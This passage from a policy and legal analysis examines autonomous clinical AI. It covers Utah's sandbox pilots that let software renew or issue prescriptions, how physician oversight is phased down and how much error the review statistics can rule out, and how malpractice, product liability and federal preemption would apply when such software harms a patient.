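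Hospitals are also expected to monitor the autonomous products they use. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems, technology companies and others. The two organizations ask hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, train staff, and assess tools for risk and bias. They also ask hospitals to keep checking tools after adopting them, more intensively where the risk is higher, and to report safety problems confidentially to independent organizations.

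The guidance is voluntary. A hospital can use accreditation to show that it meets Medicare's conditions of participation, but it does not lose accreditation merely for ignoring guidance that the Joint Commission has not made into a standard. The two organizations also planned a voluntary certification program.

A binding standard would be harder for some hospitals to meet than for others. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that hospitals have unequal infrastructure and staff, and warned against monitoring that is "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7, a trade magazine. A large teaching hospital can employ people to test its software, but a small rural one may have to rely on the vendor. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening."

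Guidance for hospitals also does little for patients whose care doesn't go through a hospital. Limbic treats people by telephone through its own medical group, so the company decides how closely to monitor its software, within whatever terms it has agreed with the FDA and Medicare.

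## State licensing law and the Utah prescribing pilots

FDA authorization would make a blood pressure program legal to sell but would not allow it to prescribe, because states reserve prescribing for licensed people. In recent years Utah has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, but the state can check each person's training before granting a license and revoke the license later. Software holds no such license, so a company whose software sends prescriptions to a pharmacy on its own risks a charge of practicing medicine without a license, however accurate the software is.

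Utah has dealt with this problem by agreeing not to enforce some of its rules. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a *regulatory sandbox*, a program that suspends specific rules for a supervised trial of a product. The first trials covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's software would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and described this as the country's first state-approved program to let AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

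### What the state agreed not to enforce

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed because the office cannot set aside another agency's rules on its own.

For 12 months, the division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorizes a renewal, as long as the company follows the terms of their agreement. The division also will not enforce some telehealth rules, and it exempts the software from the usual requirement to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Other laws still apply, including privacy law and all federal law, and patients keep their right to sue. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time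 for any reason.

Physicians also get a waiver. Every renewal carries a physician's name, and the division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the software, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians "are untouched." The waiver matters little while a physician approves each renewal. Once physicians no longer do so, a pharmacist could receive an order in the name of a physician who has never seen the request, and the state has promised not to discipline that physician for relying on the software.

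### From request to pharmacy

A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.

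The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks whether the patient has had the right blood tests and checks for interactions with other medicines. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

The agreement permits 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, birth control pills, and blood thinners such as apixaban. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic also left out injectable drugs but hopes to add some later.

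The software must escalate a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send the renewal to a Doctronic physician.

Each month the company reports how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware." The FDA's rules on reporting injuries have the same weakness.

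The signed agreement has no insurance clause. The office now says in its answers to the public that before companies enroll a patient, they must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for such claims. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

Physicians' review becomes lighter in three phases.

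| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later cases | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Phase one has a human in the loop, so the software is not yet an autonomous function. It becomes one in phase two, when physicians move onto the loop. (Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of all 1,000.)

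The office has since tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance, whereas the original 250 covered all drugs together. The difference is large for uncommon or risky drugs. Only 5 of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar medicines, so if patients requested every drug equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included about six or seven from this group, far too few to judge how well the software handles bleeding risk.

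### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. Doctronic's own physicians still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the results don't show how the software performs when it prescribes alone.

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as missing laboratory tests. The first physician agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the software recommended it. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest were too cautious. Per 1,000 cases, these percentages work out as follows.

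| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was too cautious | 87 |

Larger counts came out in October. Nonalgorithmic cites company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures probably count different things, because a request may end before the software makes a recommendation, such as when the patient gives up or the software can't verify the prescription. But if three-quarters of requests don't end in an automated renewal, the pilot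 is helping fewer people than the 72% suggests.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed. If physicians reviewed all of them, the rate was at least 2.2%, close to the 3% that neither physician accepted in the first five months.

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 renewals, and a group that reaches that number still needs the office's approval to move to the next phase. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as operating in November.

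### Why agreement does not prove safety

A second physician reviewed a recommendation only when the first objected to it, so the second review could raise the 97% figure but not lower it. If second physicians had also checked the approved cases and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the software in only about 83% of cases. According to slides from the State of Utah, the state told its medical licensing board that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't establish that a recommendation is correct, because both physicians can be wrong.

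The software and the reviewing physicians are especially likely to both be wrong when they lack the same facts. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and the physician would both treat the request as routine. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found no sign in public documents that the software has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and they noted that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

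The physicians also worked for the company, and some may have approved recommendations out of habit. In March, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reported that the state had no plan for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started one, which relied on 10 volunteer clinicians as of October.

Safety also depends on patient outcomes, which the agreement rates do not measure. About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated disagreements between its software and physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities,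 though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

#### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 cases. By the rule used above for the insulin study (three divided by the number of cases), the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in phase two would lower the upper limit to about 0.3% for those cases, but patients in that phase would already have received any wrong prescriptions.

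Rare errors are harder to find in phase three. If the software makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, about 10 patients in 10,000 will get a wrong prescription. If physicians check 10% of those 10,000 renewals, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that they will see none of the errors.

If the company checked only 5% of cases, as the agreement allows, the chance of finding at least one error would fall to about 39%. The chance would also be about 39% with a 10% sample if physicians recognized only half of the errors they reviewed. If they did find one error in 1,000 cases, they still wouldn't know how often errors occur, because the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

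The phase-three plan is reasonable for detecting a sudden, common fault, but the earlier phases need to be large enough to rule out rare and dangerous errors, and 250 cases are too few.

### The licensing board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it was available to patients. It argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn and promised to share results with it, which makes the failure to consult the board beforehand harder to defend.

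The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were approving every renewal. They also pointed out that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, which they considered contrary to the state's open meetings law.

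Because a physician was checking each renewal, the reply answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger. The board's broader objection remains unanswered, since the pilot is designed to remove that check. The American College of Physicians likewise acknowledged the current review but objected to any plan to let AI approve renewals without it. The board and the office have since formed a working group that comments on new proposals.

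#### Access to health records

Critics also wanted the software to consult patients' medical records. In its Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office concedes that Surescripts provides only "a fill record," while a doctor's record may contain kidney tests, blood pressure trends or a note that someone stopped the drug. It considered three options in May:

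- require either access to the patient's records or a free telehealth visit before the software may renew;
- recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient declines both;
- leave the pilot as it was.

The office chose the recommendation over a requirement. It argued that other renewals often happen with no more information. For example, covering doctors approve requests from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The office also feared that a requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

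These arguments are only partly convincing. An emergency refill is a stopgap, usually for 30 days, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90. People without a doctor could still have used the service under the strict option by taking the free telehealth visit. The office also relied on the drug list, which it said excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests to be used safely.

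Later in the same memorandum, the office proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. Patients on apixaban, a blood thinner, would answer questions about bleeding, have current test results on file and see a physician at about 90 days. Those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Setting rules by drug is better than using one rule for all drugs, because a missing kidney test matters for a blood thinner but not for an allergy tablet. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

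The patient's own doctor also gets no alert about a renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, although the company sends the data to Surescripts, where a connected record system can retrieve it. A doctor may therefore plan treatment on the false assumption that a patient has run out of a drug or stopped taking it.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

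Utah has since approved four more clinical pilots. Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. As many as 500,000 people in the state lack adequate mental health care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state added August AI to handle refills, Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)).

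Nolla's pilot goes furthest because its software assesses a patient's acne and selects a drug without a clinician having chosen the treatment first. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The software may prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

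The newer agreements also set numerical targets for moving beyond approval of each case, which the signed Doctronic agreement does not.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One physician, for 250 renewals in each group of medicines | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion | One clinician, for 250 renewals | More than 98% |
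| Nolla | Two independent physicians | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed exclusions |

TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion must reach 99% over the next 1,000 cases. Doctronic's software would have missed that target, since the first physicians to review its recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and even the more generous figure was 97%. Nolla's lower target may make sense, because doctors can reasonably choose different acne creams and a poor choice usually does little harm.

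The ban on missed exclusions is the more important test for Nolla, but it may be based on only a few cases. If 15 of the first 300 patients should have been blocked and the software blocked all 15, it could still miss nearly one in five such patients in the long run. The company could test the exclusions far more thoroughly with invented patients, such as hundreds who each mention a pregnancy in a different way.

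Nolla's later stages resemble Doctronic's, with weekly reviews after the fact and then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. The office says participants must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous service and restores physicians' review of every case. This stop condition is much clearer than any in the Doctronic agreement. Independent evaluators will also vet new proposals and test the systems' safeguards.

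### States that insist on a person

Other states have instead restricted the use of AI for particular decisions. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in 2025. It lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy directly with clients. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. On its face, the act would prohibit sessions like those that Limbic's voice agent holds under the FDA's TEMPO pilot. The FDA's leniency does not waive Illinois law, and federal law still applies to Utah's pilots.

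The Illinois rule prevents an unsupervised chatbot from mishandling a suicidal client. But it applies even if a company shows that its software works, and it does nothing for people who can't find a therapist. Utah's approach can produce the evidence needed to choose between the two policies, at some risk to the patients who take part.

In insurance, states have mostly required a human decision only for denials. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. An insurer's software may still approve a claim by itself. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to individually review denials based on medical necessity.

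Utah's renewal pilots are set up similarly. The software can approve a request, and a physician handles the cases it does not approve. This division protects patients better in insurance, where the insurer usually pays for a wrongly approved scan, than in prescribing. If prescribing software wrongly approves a blood thinner, the patient may bleed, and a person who reviews only the refusals will not see the error.

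More states may follow Utah. Arizona and Texas also have sandboxes, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. If Arizona allowed a similar pilot, Doctronic's software could renew a drug there by itself, even though a doctor must review an insurer's refusal to pay for it.

### Whether a state waiver changes federal duties

Utah's waiver cannot remove any duty Doctronic owes the FDA. The agreement makes the company responsible for getting every federal permission it needs, and the office says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over devices.

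The FDA has not intervened in the pilot, and *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to. This is at most enforcement discretion, and the FDA could change its mind. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the agency for permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said co-founder Adam Oskowitz.

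Federal law also requires a pharmacist to have an order from a licensed practitioner before dispensing. Phase one meets this requirement because a physician approves each renewal. For later phases, the office holds that physicians approve renewals through the protocol they set for the software. That argument is unconvincing when the doctor has never met the patient and the company attaches the doctor's name to thousands of orders.

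The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would settle this question by treating AI as a practitioner once both state law and the FDA have authorized it, so federal law would not require a physician's name. Illinois and other states could still refuse to accept AI prescribers, and a company could not rely on a state waiver alone, as Doctronic appears to be doing. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

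Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a different change, a federal sandbox in which AI developers could get waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The waivers might not be enough for prescribing software, because Congress put the requirements for device authorization and a licensed prescriber in statute, and a power to waive regulations would not necessarily apply to statutes.

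## Duties to inform, warn and refer, and liability for harm

Utah has promised not to enforce some of its rules against Doctronic, but patients can still sue if a prescription renewal harms them. A court would then apply state injury law, which developed around doctors who advise patients and are responsible for that advice. When software makes the decision, somebody else has to perform the doctor's other duties. If nobody does, the court has to decide who pays for the harm.

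### What a clinician does besides deciding

A doctor who prescribes a drug normally explains the alternatives and main risks, obtains the patient's *informed consent*, warns about side effects, and refers patients whose problems are beyond the doctor's competence. A doctor who neglects one of these duties can be liable even if the drug was a sensible choice. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know.

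| Duty | Who could perform it when software decides | What could require it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain options and risks | The software, with a clinician available for questions | Product design |
| Obtain consent | The software can ask and keep a record, but the clinic should answer for it | Product design and the clinic's contract |
| Say that software is deciding | The clinic or the software | State law and product design |
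| Warn of side effects | The software or a pharmacist | Labeling and product design |
| Recognize limits | The software | Product design, with tests |
| Refer the patient | The software starts the referral and clinic staff complete it | A contract that names the staff and a deadline |

Labeling works for facts that are the same for everyone. A leaflet can include a warning that the blood pressure drug lisinopril may raise potassium, but the software has to check whether a particular patient's potassium is already too high, so that duty belongs in the product's design. A contract is better for work that people must do after the software stops, such as calling a patient within a day. The contract should not penalize only missed referrals, because the developer could then protect itself by referring almost everyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA to consider the harm from both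 too many referrals and too few.

Pharmacists could provide some of the warnings, but many states require them to offer counseling only on new prescriptions, not on every refill. A patient may therefore renew a drug through software without discussing it with anyone.

The duty to obtain informed consent is harder to delegate to software. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a surgeon must personally give the patient the information needed for consent. The legislature later allowed other qualified practitioners to do this, but that category does not include software. Rules like this mostly cover surgery and other major procedures, so they would matter less for software that renewed a tablet prescription than for software that chose an operation.

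California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. Clinics do not have to disclose the use of AI if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A hurried review could therefore remove the warning while giving patients little protection.

Companies can also create a duty by promising that a human will decide. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let a breach-of-contract claim proceed against UnitedHealth, an insurer accused of using software to cut off payment for patients' nursing care. The insurer's documents had said clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. The judge dismissed most of the other claims because federal Medicare law displaced them.

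*AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, in Medical Economics, reports that one speaker described disclosure as layered, with information passing from developers to health systems, then to clinicians and finally to patients. An autonomous function removes the clinicians' layer, so the developer or the clinic has to write for patients directly.

### The learned intermediary rule

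Manufacturers must warn about dangers they know of or should know of. For prescription products, the *learned intermediary rule* lets them warn the doctor instead of the patient. If a patient sues over a side effect they were never told about, a manufacturer that adequately warned the doctor has a good defense. The patient may still have a claim against the doctor for not passing the warning on.

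Bexis (2026), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, finds support for the rule in every state, including 37 where the highest court or a statute has adopted it. The rule also covers devices. The law firm Reed Smith cites a 2003 Alabama case in which 3M had to warn the physicians and technicians who used its device, but not the patient.

Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) identifies three premises behind the rule: doctors have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, deal with patients directly, and are in the best position to give them personal medical information. None of these premises is true of a doctor who never sees the case.

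Courts have already addressed the duty to warn patients when no doctor is involved. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a man developed polio after receiving a vaccine at a mass immunization clinic, where no doctor had weighed the risks for him. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure such patients were warned directly. The American Law Institute, in its influential summary of product liability law, similarly states that a manufacturer must warn patients itself if it has reason to know that health professionals will not be able to reduce the risk.

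Whether the rule protects a software maker will probably depend on how much a doctor has decided. UpDoc's maker could reasonably warn the clinician about setting the maximum insulin dose too high, because the clinician chooses that limit. But a warning not to take tonight's dose while vomiting has to reach the patient. A company whose software renews prescriptions for people who find it online would have little claim to the rule's protection. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns that a maker could lose the defense or face malpractice claims even for software that clears normal scans without a physician's review.

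The change also affects the company that makes the drug. A lisinopril manufacturer writes its detailed warnings for prescribers. If software prescribes the drug, a patient might argue that no learned intermediary ever read them. The company could reply that its warning was adequate and that the software's developer failed to apply it. That seems the better argument, since a drug company can't control every program used to prescribe its product.

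### One wrongful renewal

Suppose a hospital offers its patients software that renews prescriptions by itself. A 70-year-old woman asks for more lisinopril, and the software renews it for 90 days. Two weeks earlier, the hospital's laboratory had found that her potassium was dangerously high, but a recent update had stopped the software from reading new results. Her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage. One physician wrote the renewal protocol and audits 5% of orders each month. The order lists another physician, who never saw the request, as the prescriber.

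In a *malpractice* claim, the woman must show that a professional owed her a duty, gave care below the accepted standard, and injured her as a result. In a *product liability* claim, she must show that a defective product caused her injury. Under *strict liability*, she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Kaplan and Pallier (2025) observe in *Liability Risk For AI in Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* that concern about AI has centered on physicians' malpractice, although health systems and manufacturers are involved too.

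#### The developer

Her strongest claim is against the developer, whose update caused the error. She could argue that the design was defective because the software kept renewing drugs without current laboratory results. A safer design would have stopped the renewal and sent the request to a nurse, at very little cost.

The developer might reply that its contract left medical decisions to doctors. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered a death after a clinic had used a screening program for heart disease. According to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the negligence claim against the program's developer failed "for multiple reasons", and the court sent other parts of the case back for further proceedings. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) somewhat oversimplifies the ruling by reporting that the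 developer escaped liability because its license left the final decisions to doctors. That defense would also be weaker in the lisinopril case, because no doctor made the final decision.

#### The hospital

The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. It may also have been careless itself, since it chose the software and had the potassium result in its own laboratory. A simple daily check that results were reaching the software could have prevented the injury.

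Suing the hospital as the supplier of a defective product may not make her case easier. McConnell (2024) discusses *Mottern v. Baptist Health System*, in which a woman died after a contaminated injection. Alabama's highest court let the estate use theories other than ordinary malpractice, but each still required proof that the hospital had breached the medical standard of care. Other states have different statutes, so the same software fault could lead to a different result there.

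#### The supervising physician

The physician who wrote the protocol could be liable if a competent doctor would have required a recent potassium test. The audit is a weaker basis for a claim because it had only a one in 20 chance of including the woman's order and would have taken place after the pharmacy received it.

The audit matters more if the fault had already affected other patients. Suppose the update had caused 40 wrong renewals in the previous month. A 5% random sample would then have had about an 87% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^40). If the physician skipped that month's audit, or saw a wrong renewal and did nothing, the woman could argue that a proper audit would have stopped the software before it reached her.

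#### The prescriber of record

A court could find that a physician who allows their name to be used on an order takes on a duty to the patient, because the pharmacist relied on that name to dispense the drug. The physician may argue that no doctor-patient relationship existed. If the court did find a duty, the physician's statement that they never reviewed the order would support the patient's claim more than the physician's defense. A state's promise not to discipline the physician would not decide the civil case.

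Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may also come to include AI, and AMA's *AI state advocacy policy priorities* covers physicians' liability for both using AI and not using it. If most clinics eventually have software check potassium before a renewal, a doctor who doesn't use it could fall below the standard.

#### How contracts move the money

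Suppose a jury awards the woman $5 million and finds the developer 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. In a state where each pays only its own share, the developer owes $3 million and the hospital $2 million. If the hospital had agreed to *indemnify* the developer, meaning to cover its losses, the hospital could have to pay the full $5 million. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

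A contract between two companies does not take away the patient's claim. Terms of service that she accepted herself might, but courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court invalidated a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

### Whether software counts as a product

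Strict liability applies only to products, which courts have traditionally taken to mean physical goods. The American Bar Association's *The New Frontier* (2024) explains that courts decide what counts as a product by drawing on earlier software cases and considering whether the item is tangible and what kind of service it provides. If the renewal software is a service, the woman has to prove that the developer was careless. In many states the practical difference is modest, because a design-defect claim for a product already requires her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

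The cases differ on whether software can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. It suggested, however, that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. In 2020, another federal appeals court held that a program used to assess defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

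In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. This is an early ruling by one trial judge and did not concern a medical device. The distinction still helps with medical software, where a broken link to the laboratory is a design fault but a chatbot's bad advice about lisinopril looks more like the errors in the mushroom guide.

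Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. No American appeals court appears to have decided who must pay for an injury from clinical AI that acted alone, so his statement is mostly a prediction when applied to medicine.

### What FDA authorization does to a lawsuit

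A developer may also argue that federal law blocks, or *preempts*, the claim. Section 360k of title 21 bars states from imposing device safety or effectiveness requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement because it holds the manufacturer liable for not designing or labeling the device differently.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by a woman who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, finding it equivalent to an older device without requiring any particular design. State law therefore did not conflict with any specific federal requirement.

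In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted claims over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The catheter had premarket approval, and the Court reasoned that the FDA had judged the device's safety and effectiveness and that the manufacturer could not depart from the approved design without permission. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an application for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours on a 510(k) submission.

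*Riegel* allows *parallel claims*, which rest on a state duty that matches a federal one. If the lisinopril software had premarket approval and the developer skipped a test required by its change control plan, the patient could sue over that violation. She could not win simply by arguing that the FDA should have required a better test.

De Novo devices fall between these cases, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on them. The FDA assesses a De Novo device's own safety and effectiveness and sets special controls for the type, which favors preemption. But special controls often leave the design to the manufacturer, which makes them less like the detailed approval in *Riegel*. A court would probably have to compare each claim with the controls. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), for instance, a federal appeals court held that the FDA's specific rules for tampon labels blocked a claim that the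 warning should have been stronger.

The special controls for IDx-DR, for example, require a warning about follow-up care, so a claim that the company should have worded the warning differently might fail. The controls set no minimum sensitivity, so a claim that a safer algorithm was available has a better chance.

*Riegel* does not protect software without FDA authorization, including exempt decision support, products sold under enforcement discretion, and Doctronic's service if it is unauthorized. A company that avoids the FDA's strictest review saves time and money but gives up its best protection against lawsuits.

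Preemption can also push liability toward clinicians. If it blocks a patient's claim against a device's manufacturer, she can still sue a doctor or hospital for malpractice. But if she uses a fully autonomous device at home, there may be no doctor or hospital to sue. Congress or the FDA should consider a compensation fund or another way to pay injured people before encouraging manufacturers of such devices to seek premarket approval.

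### Who should bear the cost

According to Vaidya, the provider groups told the FDA in October 2026 that makers should be responsible for generative AI devices because makers are best able to evaluate them. Hospitals make a similar argument about monitoring. According to Bettelheim, they say that many systems are black boxes whose flaws are hard for users to find.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association (AMA) brief that gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. In November the AMA also asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It would make hospitals, insurers and vendors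 responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

The insurance requirement is sensible, because a right to sue a small company is worth little if one verdict would bankrupt it. The words "as intended" weaken the proposed shield, because a developer could write instructions that tell physicians to verify every output independently. Any physician who relied on the software would then be departing from its intended use and would lose the protection. A law would need to include a test of whether the instructions were realistic for someone with 200 renewals to check.

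Device makers have focused mainly on regulation in their responses. AdvaMed still wants the FDA to keep its current approach, and it opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The Chamber's view is that a human reviewer can count as a safeguard. That is a fair point about safety, but a developer could use it in court to argue that the reviewer should have caught the mistake.

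The provider groups are right that the developer was best placed to test the update in the lisinopril case, but the developer could not see everything inside the hospital. If only developers were liable, hospitals would have less reason to check that laboratory results were arriving. Dividing liability according to what each party could control seems better than always placing it on one of them. It also fits the AMA's October framework better than a broad liability shield for physicians would.

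One speaker at the AMA panel said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes." AMA's *White House AI Action Plan* argues that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and that the law should limit their liability for its errors. But physicians who insist on making the final decision will find it hard to deny responsibility for the result.

### When a reviewer mainly absorbs blame

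Suppose the hospital responds to the woman's injury by having a physician approve every renewal, but allows only ten seconds for each. The software makes 200 errors in 10,000 renewals. If the physician catches 5% of them, the review prevents 10 wrong prescriptions. The other 190 reach patients with the physician's approval, and the physician could be sued over any of them.

That signature affects the lawsuit much more than the care. The patient can now show that a physician handled her case and missed a laboratory result. The developer can argue that it warned a learned intermediary, that its contract left the decision to a doctor, and that the doctor's approval was the real cause of the injury. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

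The physician may not pay personally, since an employer or malpractice insurer usually covers the award. But insurers must report malpractice payments made on a physician's behalf to a national database that hospitals consult when they hire, so the physician's record can suffer even when the hospital set the pace of work. The patient may benefit, because it is easier to collect from an insured physician than from a failed startup.

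The hospital and the developer may share the blame with the reviewer. If the hospital's logs show ten seconds per order, the patient can use them to argue that the hospital made careful review impossible. She could also argue that the developer should have foreseen careless approvals when it built a one-click button. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* advises health care providers to define where autonomous action ends and a physician must intervene, to document human oversight, and to review their malpractice coverage and vendor contracts. The documentation should include how long the reviewer had, which records they could open, and whether they could stop the order. Courts could then reduce a reviewer's share of the blame when the hospital or developer had withheld the time, records or authority needed for careful review.

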